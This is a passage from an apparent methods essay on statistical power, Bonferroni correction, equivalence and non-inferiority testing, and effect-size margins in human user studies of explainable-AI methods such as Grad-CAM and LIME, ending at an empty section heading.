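The calculations so far assume that researchers test only one difference. The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues had five displays, which make ten pairs. If all five displays were equally good and each pair were tested with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of finding at least one significant difference would be about 29%.

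The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result then counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.005, and the required number of people rises to

$$n\approx\frac{26.6}{d^2}$$

With this correction, detecting the observed difference between Extremal Perturbation and Grad-CAM on ImageNet would take about 930 people per group instead of 550, an increase of 70%. With the actual group sizes, the minimum detectable effect rises from 5.3 to 6.9 points. Other corrections are slightly less strict, but they all reduce power. Researchers can avoid most of this loss by choosing one main comparison before they collect data and treating the others as exploratory.

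Nguyen and colleagues mention no correction. They report p-values below 0.035 for the advantage of nearest neighbours over Grad-CAM and over the salient-object map on ImageNet, but don't say whether either was below 0.005. A t-test based on the published averages gives p-values of about 0.05 for the comparison with Grad-CAM and 0.02 for the comparison with the salient-object map.

The evidence that nearest neighbours and Extremal Perturbation hurt performance on Dogs comes from four comparisons, all with reported p-values below 0.024. T-tests on the published averages give p-values between 0.07 and 0.10. Nguyen and colleagues used a test based on the ranks of the scores, which can give a different result if a few people have extreme scores. Even so, the evidence is weaker than the word "significant" suggests.

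The main result in the study by Kares and colleagues partly holds after correcting for multiple comparisons. Three methods make three pairs, so the significance threshold would be about 0.017. Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy better than LIME users, with a p-value of about 0.001, well below that threshold. Their advantage over Guided Backpropagation users had a p-value of 0.03, so it would no longer be significant.

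### Why weak studies exaggerate effects

A study with low power usually misses a real effect. When it does find one, it tends to overestimate the effect's size, because only an unusually large observed difference can be statistically significant.

In the comparison of Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation on ImageNet, the standard error was about 1.9 points, so a difference had to exceed about 3.7 points to be significant. If the true difference were 1.27 points, every significant result would be at least 2.9 times the true size. Significant differences would average about 4.6 points in size, or 3.6 times the true difference, and about one in 24 would favour the worse method.

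The exaggeration depends only on the power:

| Power | Average size of significant results relative to the true effect |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 3.7 |

The measured advantage of nearest neighbours over Grad-CAM on ImageNet may be an overestimate. It was 3.5 points, about the smallest difference that would have been significant in a t-test with these groups. If the true advantage were only two points, one study in five would find a significant difference, and those studies would report an average advantage of about 4.5 points. The small follow-up with machine learning experts found a larger advantage of 8.7 points, but it could only have detected a true difference of more than 10. Both results favour nearest neighbours, so the direction is probably right, but I wouldn't use either number to plan a new study.

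Ortloff and colleagues used a language model to collect effect sizes from CHI papers published between 2019 and 2023, and got usable effect sizes from 599 papers. Among studies that compared separate groups of people, smaller studies reported larger effects, with a correlation of −0.29 between sample size and effect size. One possible reason is that the effects in smaller studies were exaggerated. Some papers also reported effect sizes only for significant results, and studies without significant results may not have been published. The correlation could also arise without bias, because researchers who expect a large effect may recruit fewer people.

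### What size of effect is plausible?

To plan a study, researchers need a realistic estimate of the effect size, which they can base on earlier studies. Ortloff and colleagues sorted the effects from studies with separate groups into three equal parts and took the median of each part as a typical small, medium or large effect. These medians were Cohen's d values of 0.22, 0.44 and 1.09, which would take about 324, 81 and 14 people per group to detect.

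The median study with separate groups had 50 participants. With two groups of 25, it could detect an effect of about 0.8, and it would find a typical medium effect only about a third of the time. The true effects are probably smaller than these benchmarks, for the reasons above. Ortloff and colleagues also had to use approximate formulas to convert many different statistics into d, and another common formula would give 0.56 for their medium effect. More importantly, their sample covers topics from virtual reality to computer security, so it's a poor guide to the effects of explanations.

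Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 papers in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. People who saw an AI's advice with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI support (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). They did only 0.09 standard deviations better (0.01 to 0.16) than people who saw the same kind of advice without an explanation, so most of the benefit came from the advice. This second comparison included about 7,700 participants.

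If individual scores have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, as in the ImageNet experiment, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations is about 0.7 percentage points. A study would need about 1,900 people per group to detect it. The conversion is rough because the studies used tests of different lengths.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The estimated gain was 0.05 in low-risk studies (−0.04 to 0.14) and 0.28 in high-risk studies (0.11 to 0.45). Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and was no longer statistically significant.

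Haag also compared three types of explanation:

| Type of explanation | Gain over AI advice alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between the types were not significant (p = 0.49). Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance, but the data do not support a conclusion that strong. Judging from the wide intervals for example-based and counterfactual explanations, the comparison with feature attribution had 80% power only for differences of about 0.3 to 0.4, several times the average benefit of having an explanation. So even with thousands of participants, the meta-analysis could easily have missed a difference between types that would matter to someone choosing an explanation.

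The meta-analysis helps us estimate how much individual methods, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, are likely to differ, although it doesn't compare them. If both methods help, the difference between them must be smaller than the benefit of the better one. Suppose one method improves people's scores by 0.11 standard deviations, the average for feature attribution, and another by half as much. The difference is then 0.055 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 5,200 people per group.

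Two methods can differ by more than this if one helps and the other harms. For example, LIME harmed performance in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, while SHAP did not. Extremal Perturbation may also have harmed performance on Dogs. Comparing methods can therefore be worthwhile even if explanations make little difference on average.

The gain also varied between studies, and sampling error explains only about half of that variation. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so some explanations probably improved performance by 0.3 or more and others reduced it. Five of the 68 comparisons produced most of the variation beyond sampling error, and without them the standard deviation would be about 0.1. Much of this variation may also come from differences between tasks, which would affect two methods in the same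 study equally.

Haag left out studies in which people predicted the model's output, so these small effects apply to decisions made with AI advice. Effects on people's understanding can be much larger. On the husky and wolf task, people who trained with Grad-CAM were about 21 points more accurate than people without explanations (d of about 1.5), a difference that a study could detect with fewer than ten people per group. But the difference between SmoothGrad and Occlusion on the same task was only about 1.2 points, and detecting it would take about 2,100 people per group.

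## When is a difference between two methods too small to matter?

Two explanation methods are practically equivalent if they differ by less than the smallest difference that would matter for a stated purpose, called the smallest effect of interest. A user study can show this only by ruling out every larger difference, and a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule them out. When Nguyen and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the salient-object map, which uses no information about the classifier, they could rule out differences of four percentage points but not two.

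### Why "not significant" does not mean "no difference"

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that two methods are exactly equal. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM users were 0.52 points more accurate than users of the salient-object map, and a t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of 0.79. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, but also with Grad-CAM being two points better or one point worse.

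Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the finding as a sign that there was no effect, while only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. The 76% to 85% estimate includes softer wording, such as "the groups were similar", which some earlier surveys had not counted as a misinterpretation. None of the 599 articles stated a smallest effect of interest.

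Two methods almost certainly differ at least slightly. Murphy and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who wrote that two effects are "always different—for some decimal place". A study can show that the difference is small enough to ignore, but not that it is zero, so someone has to decide how small is small enough.

### The equivalence test

An equivalence test assumes that there is a difference large enough to matter and checks whether the data contradict this. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common version, known as two one-sided tests:

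1. Before collecting data, choose a margin $\Delta$, normally the smallest effect of interest.
2. Test the hypothesis that method A is better by $\Delta$ or more.
3. Test the hypothesis that method B is better by $\Delta$ or more.
4. Conclude that the methods are equivalent within $\Delta$ only if the data reject both hypotheses at the 5% level.

If $D$ is the observed advantage of method A and $SE$ is its standard error, the two test statistics are

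$$t_A=\frac{D-\Delta}{SE}\qquad\text{and}\qquad t_B=\frac{D+\Delta}{SE}$$

For groups of about 30 people, $t_A$ must be below −1.67 and $t_B$ above 1.67. In the example, $D$ is 0.52 and, with groups of 31 and 34, the standard error is 1.96 points.

| Margin | p-value against a large Grad-CAM advantage | p-value against a large salient-object advantage | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.23 | 0.10 | Not shown |
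| 3 points | 0.10 | 0.04 | Not shown |
| 4 points | 0.04 | 0.01 | Yes |

A confidence interval gives the same answer with less work. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that two methods pass the test if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely within the margin. Here the interval runs from about −2.8 to 3.8 points, so it fits within ±4 but not within ±2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error in one direction. The overall risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, because the true difference can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

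The study had no realistic chance of showing equivalence within a two-point margin. Its interval is about 6.5 points wide, so it would not fit within the four-point range from −2 to +2 even if the two groups had scored the same.

The four-point result also needs a caveat, because nobody chose that margin before the study. Any data set shows equivalence if the margin is wide enough, and this one does for every margin above 3.8 points. A researcher who sets the margin after seeing the interval can therefore always claim equivalence. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods for such cases. For ordinary tests, it is safest to publish the margin in advance.

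Careless participants are a bigger problem for equivalence tests than for ordinary ones. Suppose one method makes attentive users four points more accurate, but half of the participants in each group answer at random. The expected difference between the groups then falls to two points. This makes a real effect harder to find in an ordinary test, but it makes different methods look alike in an equivalence test, so a badly run study can produce the result the researchers want.

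### The non-inferiority test

Sometimes a difference matters in only one direction. RISE, for example, is much slower than Grad-CAM because it runs the classifier thousands of times for each heatmap. A developer who wants to replace RISE with Grad-CAM to save time only needs to know that users won't do much worse.

A non-inferiority test therefore keeps only one of the two null hypotheses, that the new method is worse by at least $\Delta$. The test rejects this hypothesis, and the new method passes, if the lower end of the 90% interval for its advantage is above $-\Delta$.

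In the ImageNet comparison, Grad-CAM would pass as non-inferior to the salient-object map with a three-point margin, because the interval's lower end is −2.8. The reverse would not hold, because the salient-object map could be up to 3.8 points worse than Grad-CAM.

### Four possible outcomes

Researchers can run a difference test and an equivalence test on the same data, and Lakens describes the four possible combinations. Earlier results provide an example of each:

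| Significant difference? | Equivalent within the margin? | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Any difference is too small to matter | Grad-CAM and the salient-object map, margin of 4 points |
| No | No | The study can't tell | The same comparison, margin of 2 points |
| Yes | No | There is a difference, and it may be large enough to matter | Grad-CAM and no explanation on huskies and wolves (21 points), margin of 4 points |
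| Yes | Yes | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter | AI advice with and without an explanation in Haag's meta-analysis, margin of 0.2 standard deviations |

In the last example, the 95% interval for the benefit of explanations (0.01 to 0.16) lies entirely above zero but below 0.2. With a margin of 0.1, the same data would fall into the third row, because the benefit could be as large as 0.16.

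If a paper reports only "no significant difference", readers can't tell whether its result belongs in the first row, which is a finding, or the second, which is a reason to collect more data.

### How many people an equivalence test needs

Suppose two methods are in fact equally good and individual scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. For 80% power, Lakens gives the approximate number of people per group as

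$$n=\frac{2\,(1.645+1.28)^2}{(\Delta/\sigma)^2}\approx17.1\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 is the critical value for each one-sided test at the 5% level. The 1.28 takes the place of the 0.84 used in the formula for detecting a difference, because both tests have to succeed and the 20% risk of failure is split evenly between them.

The standard deviation in the ImageNet experiment averaged about 7.5 points. With that standard deviation, a margin of two points is 0.27 standard deviations, and the study needs about 240 people per group, seven or eight times as many as Nguyen and colleagues had. The last column applies the same reasoning to a non-inferiority test, which has to rule out a difference in only one direction.

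| Margin | People per group, equivalence | People per group, non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 61 | 44 |
| 3 points | 108 | 78 |
| 2 points | 241 | 174 |
| 1 point | 964 | 696 |

These numbers apply when the true difference is zero. If one method is actually one point better, showing equivalence within two points takes about 700 people per group, because the true difference is then only one point from the limit.

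### Where the margin should come from

In some fields, regulators set the margin for equivalence. Tomek and colleagues note that a generic drug counts as equivalent to the original only if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the amounts that reach the bloodstream lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Explainable AI has no such convention, so researchers have to justify their own margins.

Many would use Jacob Cohen's labels, which call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* set its margin at 0.2 because it found no earlier work on what difference would be meaningful. But Ortloff, Grohs and colleagues (2025) point out that Cohen himself warned against using the labels indiscriminately. They also looked at 43 papers on usable security and privacy from 2023 that reported a hypothesis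 test, and found that only four interpreted an effect size beyond labelling it, or justified the label.

For explanation methods, the labels also don't correspond to a fixed benefit. A d of 0.2 means 1.5 extra correct decisions per hundred if the standard deviation is 7.5 percentage points, but three if it is 15. Setting the margin in percentage points avoids this problem.

Lakens suggests that researchers without a practical or theoretical basis for a margin could use the smallest effect they have the resources to study. With 30 people per group and a standard deviation of 7.5, that would be about 5.7 points. This margin reflects what the study can rule out, but it depends on the researchers' resources rather than the users' needs. Few hospitals would call two displays equivalent if one could lead to nearly six more mistakes per hundred scans.

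It is better to start from the consequences. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, give the example of a school district that is considering a reading app. Before the trial, the district decides that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost of licences and teachers' time. Developers can do the same calculation for explanation methods. If switching to a better method costs $C$, users make $N$ decisions with it, and each wrong decision costs $L$, the switch pays for itself when accuracy rises by more than

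$$\Delta=\frac{C}{N\times L}$$

A small difference between methods matters more when they are used for more decisions. One percentage point is five decisions out of 500 but 10,000 out of a million. In the following hypothetical cases, switching methods costs $20,000, including engineering, retraining users and any extra computing time.

| Decisions | Cost of one wrong decision | Smallest gain worth having |
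|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $10 | 4 points |
| 1,000,000 | $10 | 0.2 points |
| 50,000 | $500 | 0.08 points |

A study with 61 people per group could settle the question in the first case, but the second would take about 24,000 per group. At the $10.20 an hour that Nguyen and colleagues paid, and 50 minutes per person, participants alone would cost about $400,000, which is 20 times the cost of the switch. The developer should then go with the best available estimate, because a difference that is too small to study can still be large enough to matter.

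This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but often they aren't. In cancer screening, missing a tumour is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy. The near-tie between Grad-CAM and the salient-object map also depended on the mix of right and wrong labels. If accepting a wrong label is much worse than rejecting a right one, researchers should set a separate margin for each kind of mistake, or compare the methods by the average harm from their mistakes instead of by accuracy.

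Since costs differ between users, no single margin will suit everyone. Lakens points out that an equivalence test can't show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone. A published confidence interval lets readers apply their own margins.

### Is human performance the right yardstick?

So far, we have treated a difference between methods as important only if it changes how well people perform. Some researchers think explanations should be judged this way, while others think faithfulness matters whether or not it helps the user.

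Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a specified task. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the input and the model's prediction and makes perfect use of both. An explanation computed from the input and the prediction gives this person no new information, so it can only help because real people overlook things. The ideal decision-maker's performance is therefore an upper limit on how well people can perform with any explanation. If people without explanations already come close to that limit, no score gap between methods can make much difference on that task.

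Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. LIME heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13), and heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Most of the benefit remained when random highlights replaced LIME, although it should have disappeared if faithfulness had been what helped people.

The same result supports the other side, because it shows that people can do better with an explanation that contains no true information about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes this argument with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking heatmaps, distrust the odd ones and make better decisions, although every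 heatmap misrepresents what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not use people's performance on the final task to evaluate faithfulness.

To show why this matters, they give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning. The judge may then rely on a reason that played no part in the prediction. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) likewise found that people's priorities depended on the use. Faithfulness came first for auditing a model, whereas explanations for decision support also had to be easy to understand and act on.

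The law sometimes requires accurate reasons. American lenders who turn down an applicant must state their principal reasons, and the official interpretation says that these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this amounts to requiring faithfulness. One purpose of the rule is to discourage discrimination, since a lender could otherwise give a harmless reason for a decision based on a protected characteristic. That purpose doesn't depend on whether the stated reasons help the applicant make better decisions. Software that uses attributions automatically, for example to flag classifiers that rely on the background, has no human user whose performance could be measured.

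These arguments show that a faithful explanation can be valuable even if a user study finds no benefit, but they don't show that every gap on a faithfulness metric matters. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One metric removes the words listed in an explanation and checks whether the model's score falls, while another keeps only those words and checks whether the score stays high. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive whenever it contains "great" or "superb", and a review contains both. An explanation that lists only "great" does well on the second metric but badly on the first, because "superb" is still in the review. An auditor has to decide whether the explanation is supposed to identify words whose removal lowers the score or words that keep it high on their own before asking whether a gap is large enough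 to matter.

Some later work tries to connect faithfulness with usefulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models that explain their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is close to forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg also describe as a way to test how well an explanation matches a model. They object to measuring faithfulness by success on the final task, because people can be right for reasons unrelated to the model. A study like the one by Nguyen and colleagues is therefore good evidence about usefulness but poor evidence about faithfulness.

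Even when faithfulness is the goal, a gap between two methods should be judged by what it changes. If both methods would give every rejected loan applicant the same list of reasons, a 0.02 difference in their scores doesn't matter for those notices. If the less faithful method would give a wrong reason in one more notice out of 200, then 5,000 more people in a million would be misled, which matters even without a user study. Jacovi and Goldberg call for criteria that say when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice. Those criteria also need a margin, measured in wrong reasons or missed faults rather than points of human accuracy.

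## What happens to users when explanation correctness is changed on purpose?

A margin in percentage points of human accuracy reflects what users need, but a developer comparing two explanation methods often has only their metric scores. Baer and colleagues linked metric scores to human accuracy by setting the correctness of explanations at four levels and measuring how people performed at each. Large drops in correctness clearly made people's predictions worse, but the study was inconclusive about whether the smallest drop, from 100% to 85%, had an effect.

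### Correct explanations against plainly wrong ones

Earlier experiments compared only correct and incorrect explanations. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify birds in photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and an explanation. Some participants saw a short description of the bird's features, and others saw the three most similar training pictures. The 53 participants who knew little about birds were less accurate when the explanation was incorrect. With descriptions, their final answers were right 48.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 42.9% if it was incorrect. With example pictures, the figures were 49.3% and 36.7%.

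In *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), 160 people sorted photographs of buildings into three architectural styles with advice from an AI. The advice was always right, but one group saw explanations that described features of the wrong style. Everyone then classified six more buildings without help.

| Support (40 people each) | Accuracy during the main task | Accuracy afterwards, without AI |
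|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice with incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% |

The 6.5-point difference between correct and incorrect explanations during the main task was significant (p = 0.021). The later difference of 9.2 points had a p-value of 0.085, which Spitzer and colleagues count as support for their hypothesis because they accept p-values below 0.1. The later measurement was very noisy because each person answered only six questions. Its published t-value implies a standard error of about 5.3 points, so the study had 80% power to detect only differences of about 13 points or more, even with a one-sided test and no correction for multiple comparisons.

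The smallest study, *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024), found the largest effect. It gave 22 students 19 logic puzzles with answers and explanations from a simulated chatbot. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers. When the chatbot's answer was right, students were significantly less accurate if the explanation was misleading (p < 0.001, standardised effect size 0.51). They were not significantly less confident, so they may not have noticed anything wrong. However, each puzzle apparently came with the same explanation for every student, so some of the difference could be because the puzzles with misleading explanations were harder. Cabitza and colleagues call the study exploratory.

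These results show that a bad enough explanation can hurt people's performance even if the advice is right. We can learn little from them about the small gaps between leading explanation methods, because nobody measured how far apart the "correct" and "incorrect" explanations were. In the bird study, a description counted as incorrect whether it got one feature wrong, such as mentioning a grey head on a bird without one, or got everything wrong.

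Suppose the incorrect explanations in an experiment are 60 points less correct than the correct ones, and people's accuracy falls by 6 points. If accuracy falls in proportion to correctness, a 2-point gap in correctness lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. If people instead tolerate errors up to some limit and then lose all 6 points at once, the same gap lowers accuracy by 6 points when it spans that limit and has no effect otherwise. An experiment with only two levels of correctness can't show which case is true.

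Morrison and colleagues and Spitzer and colleagues called an explanation correct if it fitted the species or style that the AI had named. An explanation can be correct in this sense but unfaithful, because an AI can name the right style for one reason and then describe another feature that also fits it.

One older experiment did measure faithfulness, but it tested the effect on trust, not performance. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) showed people tweets that a classifier had labelled as offensive or harmless, with four words highlighted. Some participants saw the words that mattered most to the classifier highlighted, and others saw random words highlighted. To check how faithful the highlights were, the researchers gave the classifier only the four highlighted words. With the most accurate version of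 the classifier, the important words reproduced the original label for 98% of the tweets and the random words for 74%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Random highlights therefore still carried considerable information. Each participant saw one of ten sets of tweets, and in one set the random words reproduced the verdict 93% of the time. Participants in the "low-fidelity" group who got that set saw explanations almost as faithful as the "high-fidelity" group's.

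### Four levels of correctness

Baer and colleagues avoided these problems by building the explanations themselves. Their 200 participants, recruited online, predicted whether an AI would put each of a series of curves in class A or class B. There was no real AI, and the researchers generated each curve as a random walk of 200 time points, then added a peak for class A or a valley for class B. This feature was 30 time points long and could be anywhere on the curve. Because the random walk had its own peaks and valleys of similar size, people could rarely find the decisive one without help.

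A heatmap laid over the curve showed where to look. In the 100% condition, the highlighted stretch matched the feature. In the other conditions, the researchers shifted it left or right so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature, which for a feature 30 time points long means a shift of 4.5, 9 or 13.5 time points. They also added the same kind of random noise and smoothing in every condition to make the heatmaps look realistic. The explanations therefore differed in correctness but not in colour, sharpness or amount of detail, which vary a lot between real methods such as Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad.

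Each participant saw only one level of correctness. They made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's decision after each one, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correctness | Participants | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 |

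Baer and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell in each of five planned comparisons. For each one, they also ran a non-inferiority test to see whether they could rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more. A ten-point drop means two extra mistakes in 20 predictions.

| Comparison | Drop in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 6.6 | −1.7 to 14.8 | Inconclusive |
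| 100% to 70% | 14.6 | 7.0 to 22.2 | Meaningful reduction |
| 100% to 55% | 16.5 | 9.0 to 24.0 | Meaningful reduction |
| 85% to 70% | 8.1 | 1.9 to 14.2 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% to 55% | 1.9 | −3.2 to 7.0 | No meaningful difference |

The researchers did not correct for running five comparisons, but the three significant drops would remain significant under the strict Bonferroni correction. Their largest p-value was 0.006, and the corrected threshold would be 0.01.

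The term "meaningful reduction" slightly overstates the result, because it means that accuracy fell significantly and that the drop could be ten points or more, not that it necessarily was. The estimated drop in accuracy between 85% and 70% explanation correctness was itself below ten points. By the same one-sided standard, only the drop between 100% and 55% correctness was shown to exceed ten points (p ≈ 0.04).

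### Why one small difference was inconclusive and another was not

When explanation correctness fell from 100% to 85%, user performance dropped by 6.6 points, with a standard error of 4.2 points. This narrowly missed the drop of about 6.9 points needed for significance in a one-sided test. Ruling out a true drop of ten points would have required an observed drop below about 3.1 points, so any result between those two thresholds, including this one, was inconclusive.

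The best estimate is that the 15% error made people lose more than one correct prediction in 20, and the interval includes both no loss and losses more than twice as large. This result is therefore not evidence that people tolerate an error of that size.

Between 70% and 55% correctness, the standard error was only 2.6 points because scores varied much less. The data rule out a drop of more than about six points, well inside the ten-point margin. But accuracy at the 70% level was already just 4.4 points above guessing, so people would have had to do clearly worse than chance for it to fall by another ten. The test was therefore almost certain to rule out a drop that large, whatever the extra errors did to the explanation.

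Someone choosing between heatmaps that are 70% and 55% correct can expect little difference on this task, mainly because neither would help much. But they should still prefer a 100% correct heatmap to an 85% correct one if it requires no extra resources.

### How many people caught on

Participants' scores were split in a way that the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly. Someone guessing would have about a 0.6% chance of doing that well, so nearly all of these people must have learned something useful. Most of the other 28 scored near 50%. If all 28 had been guessing, the successful 23 would have averaged about 92%.

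At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%, which is roughly what pure guessing would produce. If all 98 people in these two groups had tossed a coin for every answer, there would have been a better than even chance that none of them got more than 15 out of 20. The spread of scores was also close to what guessing would produce, with standard deviations of 13.1 and 12.5 points, compared with 11.2 from luck alone on a 20-question test.

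Baer and colleagues conclude that lower correctness reduced the number of people who could predict the AI well, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly. An average drop of 6.6 points may therefore not describe the effect on any individual. If people who learn to predict the AI well score 92% and the rest score 50%, a 6.6-point drop in the average means that about 16 fewer people in every hundred learn to do so.

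The practice rounds fit this account. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, average accuracy was reliably above chance by the seventh curve. In the other three groups it never was, although the 85% group did slightly better than the other two towards the end. One possible reason is that a highlight shifted to one side of a peak shows mostly a slope. The researchers chose the direction of the shift at random, so the slope rises in some class A curves and falls in others. A person who tries to learn a rule from the slope will therefore keep getting feedback that the rule is wrong.

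The 85% group is harder to interpret. After the test, participants described in their own words what they thought the AI was looking for.

| Correctness | Named the peaks or valleys | Of these, predicted at least 80% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 of 51 | 12 |
| 85% | 17 of 51 | 8 |
| 70% | 4 of 50 | 0 |
| 55% | 2 of 48 | 0 |

Slightly more people found the rule at 85% than at 100%, but fewer than half of them could use it reliably. A small error may therefore have made the rule harder to apply to new curves without making it harder to find. The numbers are small, though, and Baer and colleagues point out that a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct without much understanding. Conversely, 11 of the 23 successful people in the 100% group described a different pattern or none at all.

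Fully correct explanations were not enough for many participants. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, for example that the AI "focused on the hot areas", and never mentioned the curve underneath. A more faithful heatmap would not help these people, who might need better instructions or a different display. A developer who wants to raise average performance could gain more by helping the half who never understood the explanations than by making nearly correct explanations fully correct.

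Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of the 70% group and 37% of the 55% group, although almost nobody in those two groups could predict what it would do. A developer who relied on users' complaints would probably underestimate the harm from incorrect explanations.

### The same gap at different points on the scale

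Neighbouring levels were all 15 points of correctness apart, but the estimated effects of the three steps were 6.6, 8.1 and 1.9 points of accuracy. The effect of a score gap on users therefore depends on where the gap falls on the correctness scale. Choosing a method that is 85% correct over one that is 70% correct could prevent about eight mistakes in a hundred predictions, while choosing 70% over 55% would prevent about two.

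Baer and colleagues think this pattern suggests a threshold between 100% and 70% correctness, below which high accuracy largely disappears. But a steady decline down to the level of guessing fits the averages about as well. A straight line from the 100% group to the 70% group predicts 61.7% accuracy at 85% correctness, close to the observed 62.5%. The decline would have to stop at 50% accuracy, which the line reaches at about 61% correctness, because people who learn nothing from an explanation still get half of the answers right.

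Even the flattening is uncertain from the four averages alone. Accuracy fell 5.4 points less in the last step than the average fall in the first two, but this difference has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so it isn't statistically significant. The flattening is still probably real, because average accuracy has to level off near chance. Telling a sudden drop from a gradual one would require more correctness levels between 100% and 70%.

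The usual cutoff for localisation scores would not have detected the change that mattered most in this experiment. At the 70% level, the highlight and the feature share 21 time points and together cover 39, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 21/39, or 0.54. The other values come from the same calculation, which ignores the added noise.

| Step in correctness | Change in IoU | Drop in accuracy (points) |
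|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 1.00 to 0.74 | 6.6 |
| 85% to 70% | 0.74 to 0.54 | 8.1 |
| 70% to 55% | 0.54 to 0.38 | 1.9 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the 85% and 70% heatmaps would pass and the 55% heatmaps would fail. Yet people did significantly worse at 70% than at 85%, and hardly any worse at 55% than at 70%. A rule close to the pointing game, which checked only whether the centre of the highlight lies on the feature, would pass all four levels. A useful cutoff for this task would have to be well above 0.54, but the right value could be quite different for photographs, where people can recognise an object from part of it.

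### What the study could detect

The result was inconclusive partly because of a planning assumption. Baer and colleagues calculated that they could detect a drop of 8.6 points by assuming a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which would be right if all accuracies between 35% and 95% were equally likely.

The assumption was too high for the groups near chance and too low for the groups where some people caught on. For the comparison between 100% and 85%, the observed standard deviations of 23.7 and 17.9 raise the minimum detectable drop to

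$$2.49\times\sqrt{\frac{23.7^2+17.9^2}{51}}\approx10.3$$

points, where 2.49 is the sum of 1.645 for the one-sided test and 0.84 for 80% power. For the comparison between 70% and 55%, it falls to 6.4 points. The study was thus least sensitive near the top of the scale, which is the range that matters most to developers who are trying to perfect a good method.

If lowering explanation correctness from 100% to 85% truly reduces user performance by 6.6 points, an experiment of this size would detect the drop a little less than half of the time. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 125 people per group. Showing that the drop is smaller than the ten-point margin would take about 470 people per group, because 6.6 is only 3.4 points below the margin.

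Asking each person more questions would not help much, because most of the variation in the top group came from the split between people who understood the display and people who didn't, which a longer test wouldn't change. Even with 40 test curves instead of 20, the study would need about 110 people per group to confirm the drop. Training people until they understand the display, or measuring their ability beforehand and adjusting for it, would probably help more, because either could reduce the variation between people.

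### From a score gap to a difference in accuracy

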